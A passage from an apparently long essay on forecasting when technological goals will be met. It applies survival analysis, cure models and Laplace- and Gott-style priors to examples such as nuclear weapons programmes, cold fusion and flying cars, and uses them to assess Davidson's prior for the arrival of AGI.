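The 86% is probably too high even for likely innovations. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise 1976) compared Americans' predictions with what had happened by 1976, when the predictions were between 36 and 86 years old. A hazard of 2% a year would have fulfilled between 51% and 82% of them, depending on their age, but fewer than half had come true or were coming true. The comparison isn't exact, because the collection also includes predictions about the effects of technology, which did worse than predictions about technology itself. Still, the result fits the Japanese evidence that the easier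 items on a list are achieved fairly soon and many of the rest stay unmet for a very long time.

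## Abandoned, revived and half-met goals

Researchers may have decided that some of the unmet topics in the Japanese surveys were no longer worth pursuing. The methods described so far treat every year without success as evidence that a goal is hard, but the years after people stop working on a goal are not evidence of its difficulty.

Treating abandoned goals as right-censored from the day people gave up is correct only if they had the same prospects as goals of the same age that people kept pursuing. But people tend to give up when the prospects look poor. Statisticians call this *informative censoring*, which means that the reason a case drops out of observation is related to how long it would have taken.

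Suppose there are 100 goals. Fifty are promising, with a hazard of 2% a year, and 50 are hopeless, but nobody can tell them apart at first. After 20 years researchers learn which are hopeless and abandon them. If they had kept working on all 100, they would have met 32 within 50 years. A Kaplan–Meier estimate that treats the abandoned goals as censored puts the share met by then at 55%. By year 20 the curve, which shows the estimated share of goals still unmet, has fallen to 0.83, which is correct. After that, only promising goals remain under observation, so the curve falls by 2% a year, as if the hopeless goals would have done equally well.

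### Success while effort lasts, and success overall

A *competing risk* is an event that prevents or postpones the one a forecaster is interested in. While people are working on a goal, they may achieve it in any given year, or they may give it up, and each event has its own hazard. Let s be the hazard of success while effort lasts and g the hazard of giving up. If both are constant and nobody returns to an abandoned goal, the share of goals that people meet within t years is

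s/(s + g) × (1 − e^(−(s + g)t))

This share never exceeds s/(s + g), however long one waits. If the two hazards are equal, for example, people would eventually meet half the goals and abandon the other half.

If nobody gave up, the share met within t years would instead be

1 − e^(−st)

provided that the goals people did abandon had the same hazard of success as the rest. This formula tells a government how long a project is likely to take if it keeps paying for it. The longer formula gives the chance that a project starting today will ever succeed, including the chance that somebody cancels it. A forecaster who is confident that AI research will continue needs s, and one who isn't also needs an estimate of g.

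### National nuclear weapons programmes

States have often given up trying to build nuclear weapons, so their programmes provide data on both hazards. The compiler of the amateur survey of technology timelines counted 34 states that had tried to get the bomb, of which nine succeeded, or 26%. Six of the 25 failures have uncertain histories. Without those six, the successes took 14 years on average and the failures ended after 20. The exposure, in years of work on a bomb, is therefore

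9 × 14 + 19 × 20 = 506 years

Nine successes and 19 failures in 506 years put the annual rate of success, s, at about 1.8% and the annual rate of giving up, g, at about 3.8%. In any given year, a state was about twice as likely to give up as to succeed.

| Years from the start | Succeed, allowing for giving up | Succeed if nobody gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22% | 30% |
| 50 | 30% | 59% |
| No limit | 32% | 100% |

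These figures assume constant hazards, under which successes and failures would both last 18 years on average. The observed averages were 14 years for successes and 20 for failures, but durations varied so much within each group that chance could easily explain the gap. The 100% comes entirely from the assumption that the hazard of success never falls to zero.

Political scientists have compiled more careful records. *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (Singh and Way, 2004) divides the path to a nuclear weapon into three stages: exploring the option, pursuing it and acquiring a weapon. *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2012) prints an updated version of Singh and Way's dates. *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) documents each state's decisions and notes where other researchers disagree. *Codebook and Data Notes for “Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation”*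 (Jo and Gartzke, 2006) generally dates a programme from the year a state's leader authorised it until a leader stopped it. *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (Hymans) adapts Singh and Way's list and keeps only dedicated projects.

| Data set | What counts as trying | States | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur survey | Attempting to get a bomb | 34 | 9 | 26% |
| Bleek | At least exploring the option | 31 | 10 | 32% |
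| Way and Weeks | Exploring or pursuing | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| Jo and Gartzke | Having a programme | 21 | 9 | 43% |
| Way and Weeks | Pursuing | 19 | 10 | 53% |
| Bleek | Launching a programme | 17 | 10 | 59% |
| Hymans | Running a dedicated project | 17 | 10 | 59% |

The researchers nearly agree on the number of successes. Jo and Gartzke count nine because they finished their list before North Korea's first test, in October 2006. The survey also counts nine, but it may leave out South Africa, which built weapons and later dismantled them. The number of attempts is much less certain, and the success rate under the narrowest definition of an attempt is more than double the rate under the broadest. Even Bleek's count of launched programmes is given as 17 in one summary and 16 in another.

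The durations also change with Way and Weeks's dates, by which the successful states took about 11 years from the start of pursuit and the states that gave up stopped after about 14. Iran was still trying when the data ended in 2009. These dates give a hazard of success of about 4% a year, more than twice the survey's 1.8%, probably because the survey also counts years in which a state did little more than hold meetings. The survey's compiler says the Swiss and Yugoslav committees "never got anywhere".

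India's nuclear project shows how much a project's measured length can depend on the counting rules. According to Jo and Gartzke, Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri authorised a nuclear explosives project in late 1964, and his successor, Indira Gandhi, cancelled it in 1966 but authorised another in 1972. Some scientists kept working in between without permission. India exploded a device in 1974 but did not have weapons ready for quick assembly until 1988. Hymans ends the project with the test, after 10 years, while Way and Weeks end it in 1988, after 24. Counting only the authorised years before the test gives about four.

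These records are also a limited guide to new technology because almost every state was repeating what another had already done. In Hymans's list, only the American project, which he dates from 1942, began before anyone knew that a bomb would work. The others can't be used to estimate how often a new kind of technology turns out to be possible. Success was not routine even after a bomb was known to be possible. All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average, but only three of the ten that began later had succeeded when Hymans wrote, and those three took about 17 years.

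### Bounds for abandoned projects

Whether censoring is informative depends on why states stopped trying to build a bomb. Jo and Gartzke's notes include many reasons that had little to do with engineering. Germany and Japan lost a war, South Korea accepted American guarantees of protection, and Romania's regime collapsed. None of these reasons shows that the state couldn't have succeeded if it had continued.

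Hymans doubts that a lack of will alone explains the failures. Every state on his list had decided to build a bomb, and France succeeded in under six years even though several of its prime ministers wavered. He blames political leaders who mismanaged their scientists. If he is right, many of the projects that stopped were going badly, so treating them as ordinary unfinished projects would overstate the chance of success.

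When the reasons for abandoning projects are unknown or disputed, a forecaster can calculate the success rate under different assumptions and report the range. Within 20 years of starting, nine of Hymans's 17 projects had succeeded, states had given up five, and three were still running. Here the forecaster would calculate how many of the 17 would have succeeded within 20 years if every state had kept trying.

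If the five abandoned projects could never have succeeded, the answer is 9/17, or 53%. This is also the share that actually succeeded, because the list shows what happened to every project in its first 20 years.

If the forecaster treats the five abandoned projects as ordinary unfinished ones, the Kaplan–Meier method applies. Five projects had succeeded by the end of year six, which lowers the curve, the estimated share of projects yet to succeed, to 0.71. Syria's project dropped out after six years and South Korea's after eight, so China's success in year nine counts as one out of ten projects under observation instead of 12. Each abandoned project therefore gives later successes more weight. The curve reaches 0.33 in year 18, so the estimated chance of success by then is 67%.

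| Assumption about the five abandoned projects | Success within 20 years |
|---|---|
| They could never have succeeded | 53% |
| They were ordinary unfinished projects | 67% |
| All five would have succeeded by year 20 | 82% |

If the abandoned projects had prospects no better than those that continued, the true rate is between 53% and 67%, apart from chance. That assumption is plausible for most technological goals, but perhaps not for nuclear weapons. *(Nuclear) Change of Plans* (Mattiacci and Jones, 2016) used a model in which states can move from having no programme to pursuing weapons, acquiring them, or giving up. It found that states with more of the necessary technology were more likely to acquire weapons but also more likely to reverse course, since they could restart more cheaply. If states with good prospects gave up more readily, the true rate could be above 67%, though not above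 82%.

The range widens with the number of abandoned goals. In the amateur survey, where 19 of the 28 states with clear histories gave up, it runs from 30% to 59% over 50 years. A forecaster can narrow it by finding out why people stopped. Projects that ended with a lost war or a change of government can reasonably count as unfinished, while projects that ended because the science failed support an estimate closer to the lower bound.

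### Cold fusion

Most scientists abandoned cold fusion as a goal because the science failed, though some later took it up again. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a simple laboratory cell. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium collected in a palladium electrode, and they reported more heat than chemistry could explain. Most laboratories that tried to repeat the experiment found nothing. By the end of the year a panel advising the US Department of Energy had found the evidence unconvincing, though a small group of enthusiasts continued the work.

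A historian who recorded achievements when people announced them would have listed cold fusion as a success in March 1989, then had to remove it. A sensible rule is therefore to record an achievement only after an independent team has repeated the result, using the date of the original experiment.

In 2015 Google brought together and funded researchers from several institutions to re-examine cold fusion. They published their findings in *Nature* in 2019. According to Energy Daily, they found no evidence for the earlier claims but identified several questions worth further study.

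One member of the group, Curtis Berlinguette, continued this work at the University of British Columbia. The university's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025) describes the result, which his team published in *Nature* that August. Their bench-top machine fires deuterium ions at a palladium target. Some of the ions lodge in the metal, and others hit them and fuse. Switching on an electrochemical cell connected to the target loaded more deuterium into the palladium, giving the beam more to hit. *Electrochemically-enhanced nuclear fusion of deuterium*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that this raised the fusion rate by 15%, give or take two percentage points.

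The experiment provides better evidence of fusion than the one in 1989 because the team detected neutrons, which fusion releases, instead of relying on heat. But according to Nature Asia, the machine produced only about a billionth of a watt of fusion power for every 15 watts it consumed, so its output would have to rise 15 billion times to break even. Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) also describes it as unlikely to lead to a new energy source.

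Whether this counts as success depends on the wording of the goal. If the goal is fusion inside a metal on a laboratory bench, Ernest Rutherford's laboratory achieved it in 1934 by firing deuterium ions at targets containing deuterium, 55 years before Fleischmann and Pons made their claim. If the goal is to get more energy out of such a device than goes in, without a hot plasma, it remains unmet.

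Serious effort has increased since 2015. Berlinguette's laboratory, on its University of British Columbia page, offers the machine as a testbed and invites other scientists to use the experiment as a reference. In August 2026, Berkeley Lab (2026) advertised a method that uses particles from a radioactive source to trigger fusion in metals at room temperature, presenting it as a cheap source of radiation that users can turn on and off. A working radiation source would be a real achievement, but it would not be the power source people hoped for in 1989.

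Reviving work on an unmet goal adds to its years of exposure, and how many it adds depends on the counting rule. Counted from 1989, the goal has 37 years of exposure by 2026. If only periods of organised mainstream effort count, as Davidson assumes for AGI, it has roughly 12 years, one in 1989 and 11 since 2015.

The revived goal should also keep its original start date. A historian who closed the record in 1989 and opened a new one in 2015 would record two short attempts instead of one long attempt with a gap. Splitting the record makes no difference if the hazard is constant, since the total exposure is 12 years either way, but it matters in a Kaplan–Meier calculation, because the recent work would count as the first 11 years of a new goal instead of ages 26 to 37 of an old one.

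### Flying cars

People have built several flying cars, but it is hard to decide when the goal was achieved. Glenn Curtiss, an American aircraft maker, exhibited a car with wings in 1917, but it managed only short hops. Waldo Waterman's Arrowbile, which could both fly and drive, first flew in 1937. In 1950 American regulators certified Robert Fulton's Airphibian, whose owner could leave the wings and tail at the airport and drive away. They certified Moulton Taylor's Aerocar in 1956, but its makers built only six.

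Regulators have continued to approve new designs. Slovakia certified the AirCar, a sports car with folding wings, in January 2022. China certified the EH216-S, an electric aircraft that carries two passengers and no pilot, in October 2023. Newspapers often call such aircraft flying cars, although the EH216-S can't drive on a road. Flying cars of any kind are still not an ordinary means of transport in 2026.

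| Milestone | Reached | Years since 1917 |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle flies and drives | 1937 | 20 |
| A regulator certifies one | 1950 | 33 |
| A regulator certifies an electric, pilotless passenger aircraft | 2023 | 106 |
| Ordinary people use them widely | Not yet | 109 so far |

The amateur survey lists flying cars as not yet achieved, so its compiler must have meant something like the last row. He mentions prototypes from 1926, probably meaning Henry Ford's "flivver", a tiny aeroplane that newspapers compared to a car but nobody could drive on the road.

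One such goal can noticeably change an estimate from a short list. The invented list of ten goals had five achievements in 655 years of exposure, for a mean of 131 years. Counting flying cars as a success after 33 years gives six achievements in 688 years, and the mean falls to 115. Counting them as unmet after 109 years gives five achievements in 764 years, and the mean rises to 153. The difference comes entirely from the choice of milestone, so a forecaster should give both figures or use the milestone that best matches the technology being forecast.

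Neither certification nor widespread use is a good match for AGI, because Davidson's definition limits cost but doesn't require adoption. The nearest equivalent among flying cars would be a vehicle that did the work of a car and a light aircraft for no more than the two cost separately. The Airphibian's certificate doesn't show that it met this standard. Noise, safety rules and the need for a pilot's licence also put buyers off, so the lack of flying cars on the roads doesn't prove that nobody could meet it.

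## Very hard goals and impossible ones

Most of the calculations so far use the same hazard for every goal on a list. Real lists mix easy goals with very hard ones, and some include impossible ones. On such a list, the longer a goal has gone unmet, the harder it is likely to be.

### Why the hazard of a mixed list falls

Suppose half the goals on a list have a mean duration of 30 years and the other half 300 years, and that each goal's own hazard never changes. The share still unmet after t years is

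S(t) = ½ e^(−t/30) + ½ e^(−t/300)

| Years since people set the goals | Share still unmet | Easy goals among the unmet | Chance of success per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 1.8% |
| 30 | 64% | 29% | 1.2% |
| 70 | 44% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 150 | 31% | 1% | 0.4% |

The yearly chance falls by almost two thirds in 70 years even though no goal has become harder. People reach the easy goals first, so the hard ones make up a growing share of those left. The list's hazard at any moment is the average hazard of the goals still open, and it falls at a rate equal to the variance of those hazards. It stays constant only if all the open goals are equally hard.

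The mean duration on this list is 165 years. A forecaster who assumed a constant hazard would calculate a rate of 0.6% a year from that mean, which is a third of the true rate for a new goal and nearly twice the true rate for one that has been open for 150 years.

The hazard may also fall because people lose interest in a goal as it ages, which lowers that goal's own hazard. Durations alone can't separate the two explanations. New money could revive an old goal whose hazard fell through neglect, but it would do less for one that is still open because it was always hard.

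### Goals that nobody can reach

Medical statisticians deal with a similar mixture when a treatment cures some patients for good and the others eventually relapse. Their *cure model* goes back to Boag (1949) and Berkson and Gage (1952), according to *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026). For technological goals, let π be the never-achieved fraction, the share of goals that would stay unmet however long one waited, and let S₀(t) be the survival function of the rest. Then

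S(t) = π + (1 − π) S₀(t)

The survival curve S(t) levels off at π, the share of goals that are impossible, instead of falling to zero. By Bayes' theorem, a goal still unmet after t years has a π / S(t) chance of being impossible.

Suppose half the goals on a list are impossible and the rest have a constant hazard with a mean of 50 years. After 70 years, 25% of the achievable goals are still open, so the chance that an unmet goal is impossible is

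0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 80%

This result depends heavily on both assumptions. If only a tenth of the list were impossible to begin with, the chance would be 31%. If half were impossible but the achievable goals took 300 years on average, it would be 56%, because 70 years without success would be normal for an achievable goal.

### Impossible or merely slow

A forecaster can't estimate π from a list that covers a limited period. The next table compares two lists. On list A, half the goals are impossible and the rest have a mean time to achievement of 50 years. On list B, every goal is achievable, but 57.5% have a mean time of 1,000 years and the others a mean of 44.

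| Years | Still unmet on list A | Still unmet on list B |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80% | 80% |
| 50 | 68% | 68% |
| 75 | 61% | 61% |
| 100 | 57% | 56% |
| 300 | 50% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 21% |

With a century of data, telling lists A and B apart with any confidence would take more than ten thousand goals, even though people eventually reach every goal on list B and only half of those on list A.

*A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions. The first is whether different values of π and S₀ could produce the same complete curve. For the usual choices of S₀ they can't, so knowing the complete curve would be enough to determine both. The second is whether real data extend far enough. Follow-up must last until every patient who is going to relapse has done so, because otherwise late survivors who are cured can't be distinguished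 from those who aren't. *Nonparametric estimation of conditional cure models for heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) points out that an analyst who wrongly believes follow-up was long enough will overestimate the cured share. On list B, that analyst might conclude that the 56% of goals still unmet after a century are impossible, when none of them are.

Statisticians usually look for a long plateau at the end of the Kaplan–Meier curve, according to *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024). The invented list of ten goals has one, at 0.36 from year 90 to year 120. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a formal test by Maller and Zhou that asks whether such a gap could be due to chance. The analyst measures the gap between the last success and the longest observation, which here is 30 years, and counts the successes in the 30 years before the gap. There are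 two, at 70 and 90 years. With ten goals the test statistic is

(1 − 2/10)^10 = 0.11

The follow-up passes the test only if this value is below 0.05, so the plateau isn't good evidence that some goals are impossible. The test is also known to pass data too easily.

Another check, by Selukar and Othus, divides the estimated S₀ by the estimated S at the end of follow-up and requires a result below 5%. For list A the ratio is still 40% after 70 years and doesn't fall below 5% until year 183. Few technological goals have records that long. Even with such a record, the check depends on choosing the right shape for S₀, and a slow group like the one on list B could make it give the wrong result.

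Errors of this kind happen in practice. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite a study that fitted cure models to six cancer trials at two dates each. The early estimates of mean survival sometimes differed considerably from the later ones, in an unpredictable direction. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues recommend asking doctors whether a cure is plausible before fitting a cure model. The equivalent for a technological goal is to ask whether the laws of nature allow it.

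### Perpetual motion

At least one long-sought goal, a perpetual motion machine, is physically impossible. Inventors have designed such machines since at least the twelfth century, when the Indian mathematician Bhāskara described a wheel that would turn by itself. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine them. It argued that a force can't produce an effect greater than its cause, and complained that the search had ruined families. It also stopped examining solutions to three geometry problems: doubling the cube, dividing any angle into three equal parts, and squaring the circle.

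The Academy made this decision before anyone had proved it right. Physicists established the conservation of energy, the first law of thermodynamics, in the 1840s. The second law, from about 1850, also rules out a machine that would conserve energy but run forever by turning the heat of its surroundings entirely into work. Mathematicians proved in 1837 and 1882 that nobody can solve the three geometrical problems with ruler and compass.

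People have also achieved goals that scientists had called impossible. Jérôme Lalande, an astronomer in the same Academy, wrote in 1782 that it was impossible for a person to rise into the air. A balloon carried two men over Paris the following year.

Perpetual motion has been an open goal for 876 years, counting from about 1150. Adding it to the ten-goal list raises the exposure from 655 years to 1,531 and the estimated mean from 131 years to 306. One very old goal can therefore outweigh all the others if the forecaster assumes a constant hazard. In a cure model, perpetual motion would count only as one more goal that may be impossible.

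Whether a perpetual motion machine belongs on the list of past goals depends on what the forecaster knows about the new goal. Someone in 1300 who wanted to know how often people achieve mechanical goals should have included it, because nobody could yet have shown that it differed from the rest. A forecaster today whose goal breaks no known law of physics should compare it with past goals that broke no law known when they were set, which excludes a perpetual motion machine from 1900.

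### Feasibility judged in advance

A forecaster may reasonably limit a reference class to feasible goals, but only if somebody judged them feasible before the outcome was known. Suppose scientists in 1900 considered 100 goals feasible. People have since met 50 of them, and scientists now think 30 of the rest were impossible. If the forecaster deletes those 30, the success rate rises from 50% to 50/70, or 71%.

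The higher figure is wrong for a new goal that scientists consider feasible today, because their opinion is the same kind of evidence as scientists' opinions in 1900, some of which were mistaken. Removing infeasible goals in hindsight removes only failures, since meeting a goal proves it feasible, but judging feasibility in advance also removes some goals that people later meet. Chemists in 1900 generally regarded the elements as unchangeable, so a list of goals they thought feasible would have left out turning one metal into another, which was on Boyle's list and has since been done.

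One of Davidson's four reference classes for AGI has this problem. It consists of ambitious but feasible technologies that an established scientific field is trying to develop, and he considers it the most informative of the four. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years to complete, and all of them succeeded, so we know in hindsight that they were feasible. The only evidence that AGI is feasible is current expert opinion and the example of the brain. Davidson acknowledges the selection bias and allows for it in his more conservative estimate.

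Hindsight is acceptable when the evidence about the new goal is equally strong, as it was for any state that began a nuclear weapons project after 1945.

To judge feasibility in advance, Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, recommends what the engineer Eric Drexler called "theoretical applied science". Researchers use established physical laws and computer simulations to study systems that nobody can build yet. Bostrom considers this the best method available but admits that it doesn't always give a clear answer. His example is molecular nanotechnology, the construction of objects molecule by molecule, which researchers had studied at length in this way without agreeing whether it was feasible.

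### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom's *technological completion conjecture* is that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological work doesn't effectively stop. He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. How one pours determines where the first piles form, but the sand eventually fills the whole box if the pouring continues.

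In terms of the cure model, the conjecture is that π contains only impossible goals and that S₀(t) falls to zero. It gives no dates and would be true even if every remaining possible goal took 10,000 years to achieve.

Bostrom names two ways in which it could be false. A technology might be consistent with physical law but so hard to develop that unlimited effort would never be enough, or people might be able to develop it and never do so. The first can happen without any sudden barrier. Over a very long time, the share of goals that people reach depends on the sum of the yearly hazards. Take a hazard that starts at 2% and falls as

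h(t) = 50 / (50 + t)²

The hazard never reaches zero, but it adds up to only 1 over all future time, so e^(−1), or 37%, of such goals would never be met. If the hazard fell more slowly, as 1/(50 + t), its total would grow without limit and people would eventually reach every goal.

The historical record can't refute the conjecture, because an unmet goal may always be met later. The best evidence against it would be a capability that is clearly possible, perhaps because it occurs in nature, but that people have failed to achieve despite centuries of sustained work, while other fields advanced. A permanent and effective ban on some technology would also count. A merely abandoned project would not, nor would the disappearance of a particular machine, because the conjecture is about capabilities and a different technology could supply the same one. Successes support the conjecture only weakly,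 because we would also expect them if a few possible goals were permanently out of reach.

### Unknown difficulty

A forecaster with a single new goal doesn't know whether it is easy or hard. Laplace's rule of succession is the oldest way to calculate with this uncertainty. Let p be the unknown chance of success in each trial, and suppose that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of n failures in a row is the average of (1 − p)^n over all these values:

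∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1)

The chance of n + 1 failures is 1/(n + 2). Dividing this by the chance of n failures, 1/(n + 1), gives the chance that the next trial fails too, (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance that it succeeds is therefore 1/(n + 2). Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the 2 as two imaginary trials, one success and one failure, that the forecaster adds to the real ones.

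Davidson criticises the rule for being absurdly optimistic at the start. With one-year trials, it gives any project a 50% chance of success in its first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. The ten-year chance is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

His own framework replaces the assumption that all values of p are equally likely with a more flexible curve, the beta distribution, which has two settings. The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance of success in the first year. The number of virtual successes, v, determines how strongly failures lower the estimate. After n failed years the chance for the next year is

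1 / (N + n/v)

With one virtual success this is 1/(N + n). The chance of no success in n years is the product of the yearly chances of failure, in which nearly everything cancels:

(N − 1)/N × N/(N + 1) × … × (N + n − 2)/(N + n − 1) = (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n)

If the first-trial probability is 1/N, the cumulative probability of success reaches one half after N − 1 years. A first-trial probability of 1/100 therefore gives an even chance of success within 99 years. Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule of succession.

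The number of virtual successes, v, reflects how much goals differ in difficulty. If a first-trial probability of 1/100 is followed by 100 years of failure, the yearly chance falls to 1/110 if v is 10, 1/200 if v is 1 and 1/300 if v is 0.5. Davidson recommends a lower v when the cases in a reference class vary widely, because a long failure is then stronger evidence that the new goal is hard. The same effect lowers the hazard of a mixed list. If all the goals were equally hard, v would be infinite and the hazard constant. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1, partly because he finds the resulting changes reasonable, so his choice depends more on judgement than on data.

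### Rules that use only the age of a goal

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) addresses the problem that the rule's estimates depend on the length of a trial. In its example, two seismologists have seen no earthquakes for ten years and want to estimate the chance of another decade without one. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 2/3, while the other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. As the trials become shorter, the estimate approaches one half.

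They therefore work in continuous time and look for a prior on the yearly rate that stays the same whether one measures time in days or decades. The only such prior is proportional to one divided by the rate. If there have been S successes in T years, it gives a chance of

(1 + t/T)^(−S)

that the next t years contain none. With no successes the formula breaks down, because it makes success impossible. For that case Sevilla and Erdil take the limit of Laplace's rule for ever shorter trials, which amounts to adding one virtual success:

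1 / (1 + t/T) = T/(T + t)

A goal that has been open for 70 years then has a 50% chance of staying open for another 70. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule is too optimistic when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the goal has been open for only a short time. In such cases they recommend a framework like Davidson's.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had published the same formula in 1993. He justified it with the random-moment argument that Lipton later applied to P versus NP. When Gott saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, it was eight years old. He estimated a 50% chance that he was seeing the wall in the middle half of its existence, in which case it would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later.

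In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), Caves objects that the reasoning works only for someone who doesn't know how old the Wall is. A visitor who knows its age should start with whatever they believed about how long such walls last, and rule out durations of less than eight years. Gott's rule gives a 50-year-old woman a one in two chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of six elderly dogs, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog wouldn't live to twice its age. Gott declined. In a sequel, *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), Caves reported that all six dogs had died and that he would have won every bet.

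Gott's rule follows from a prior density proportional to 1/T², where T is the total duration. Caves accepts it as the best choice for something with no identifiable time scale, so his objection applies to technological goals only if they have one. The records of other goals suggest that they have at least a rough one, and Gott's rule doesn't use those records. Assuming a constant hazard is the opposite mistake, because it leaves out the goal's age. Davidson's formula uses both, since the yearly chance depends on N + n, where N is a time scale from the reference class and n is the number of years of failure so far.

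| Years the goal has been open | Constant hazard of 1% | Davidson's formula, N = 100 | Gott's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 67% |
| 70 | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| 300 | 10% | 2% | 3% |

The table gives the chance of success in the next ten years. Gott's rule is hard to believe for a goal set five years ago, but it comes close to Davidson's formula for a very old goal, where the years of failure far exceed N.

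### Estimating N from a list

Forecasters can estimate N from data instead of choosing it by intuition. In continuous time, Davidson's formula with one virtual success becomes

S(t) = N/(N + t)

This survival function describes a list of goals whose hazards follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/N per year. The median duration is N years, but the mean is infinite because the list has so many very slow goals. A tenth of the goals are still unmet after 9N years.

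An achieved goal now contributes N/(N + t)² to the likelihood, and an unmet one contributes N/(N + t). The best estimate of N is about 47 from the five successes on the ten-goal list alone, and about 113 when the five unmet goals are included. Including them lowers the estimated chance of success in a goal's first year from 2.1% to 0.9%, so leaving them out makes that chance look more than twice as high as it should. With only ten goals, the estimate of N is still very uncertain, with a rough 95% range of 37 to 340.

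Ten goals also cannot show which model is right. The records are about 1.7 times as probable under the best constant hazard as under this model with N = 113, and about three times as probable as under a cure model in which half the goals are impossible and the rest have a mean of 60 years. These differences are small given how much the models' predictions differ.

| Model fitted to the ten goals | Met within 50 years | Met within 120 years | Met within 300 years |
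|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, mean of 131 years | 32% | 60% | 90% |
| Unequal difficulty, N = 113 | 31% | 52% | 73% |
| Half impossible, the rest with a mean of 60 years | 28% | 43% | 50% |

The models give nearly the same forecasts for the first 50 years, for which the list has the most data. By 300 years, far beyond the age of the oldest goal on the list, the forecast depends mainly on the choice of model.

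## What the corrections do to a prior for AGI

Davidson finds that the first-trial probability, 1/N, affects his AGI forecast more than any other input to his formula and is the hardest to estimate. He bases it partly on his list of past achievements, so survivorship bias can enter the forecast through it.

### The factor of three

The list comes from the supplement, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*.

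| Achievement | Period | Years |
|---|---|---|
| The standard model of particle physics | 1895–1970 | 75 |
| The atomic bomb | 1930–1945 | 15 |
| The periodic table | 1789–1871 | 82 |
| How DNA, RNA and proteins are related | 1927–1957 | 30 |
| Rapid reading, writing and editing of DNA | 1927–2020 | 93 |
| Most of today's classes of antibiotics | 1900–1962 | 62 |
| Powered flight, up to the moon landing and the jumbo jet | 1900–1969 | 69 |
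| From the digital computer to three billion internet users | 1945–2015 | 70 |
| From the first solar panel to 2.6% of the world's electricity | 1881–2017 | 136 |
| Electrification of the United States and Britain | 1880–1960 | 80 |
| From the first commercial steam engine to 80% of American power | 1712–1860 | 148 |

With two entries for DNA, the list has 11 durations. Their median is 75 years, as in the main study, and their mean is 78, as in the supplement. The last four entries measure how long a technology took to spread. Without them the mean is 61 years, so including them makes progress look slower than it was, whereas survivorship bias makes it look faster.

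According to the supplement, a naive reading of the list gives a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50. The optimistic estimate is 1/50, which gives AGI an even chance of arriving within about 50 years of the start. The conservative estimate is 1/300, which gives it a 25% chance within 100 years. One reason for the lower figure is that AGI may be more ambitious than anything on the list. It may also consist of thousands of separate systems, each built for a narrow task, which might take more than a century to finish. Finally, the list leaves out failed projects, so Davidson divides the first-trial probability by three to correct for the omission.

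The supplement doesn't derive the factor of three, but the method used earlier to estimate N from a list can test it. The 11 successes alone give an N of about 68. To triple that, the list would also need about 16 unmet goals, each open for 100 years. Then 11 of the 27 goals, or 41%, would have been met, which is close to the share met for Boyle's wishes (42–58%) and for Kahn and Wiener's innovations (45–49%).

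Each of the lists written in advance also gives a value of N directly. If people met a share F of the goals within t years, then

N = t(1 − F)/F

This gives about 35 to 40 for Kahn and Wiener's innovations, 180 for the fully realised topics in the fifth Japanese survey, 400 for the promising medical discoveries, and 260 to 500 for Boyle's wishes. Both 100 and the conservative value of 300 are well inside this range. The advance lists therefore support some correction for missing failures, but we can't tell from them whether the right factor is two, three or five.

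### Two reasons for a smaller correction

The supplement argues that two facts about AGI slightly offset the selection bias, because they make AGI resemble the successes more than the failures. One is that researchers have kept trying. Davidson counts a year as a trial only if a serious field made a sustained effort to develop AGI that year, and people would probably not keep that up for long if the goal were hopeless.

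The strength of this argument depends on how readily people abandon hopeless goals. Suppose half of all goals are hopeless, and people reach the others at a rate of 1% a year and never abandon them. If people abandon hopeless goals at a rate of 3% a year, then 80% of the goals still being pursued after 70 years are achievable. If they abandon hopeless goals at only 1% a year, 50% are achievable, the same as at the start, and if they never abandon them, 33% are. Continued pursuit of a goal is therefore evidence that it is achievable only if people abandon hopeless goals faster than they reach achievable ones.

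States in the amateur survey of nuclear programmes gave up about twice as often as they succeeded, but many quit for political reasons, so their quitting is little evidence that their projects were hopeless. A field can also persist for reasons unrelated to its most ambitious goal. AI research has produced speech recognition, machine translation and much else that people would have paid for even if AGI were impossible. Seventy years of effort is therefore weaker evidence that AGI is possible than it would be if the research had no useful by-products.

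The other fact is that most experts think AGI is feasible. The advance lists offer some support for adjusting the prior on this basis, because goals that experts expected to reach did better than old dreams. Kahn and Wiener's innovations have an N of 40 or less, compared with at least 260 for Boyle's wishes. However, much of the gap may come from the growth of research since the 1660s, and Kahn and Wiener chose only innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Davidson calls a technology feasible if a large proportion of experts think it will eventually be possible and a reasonable proportion think it may be possible within a number of decades. This standard is lower than Kahn and Wiener's, so it justifies a smaller adjustment.

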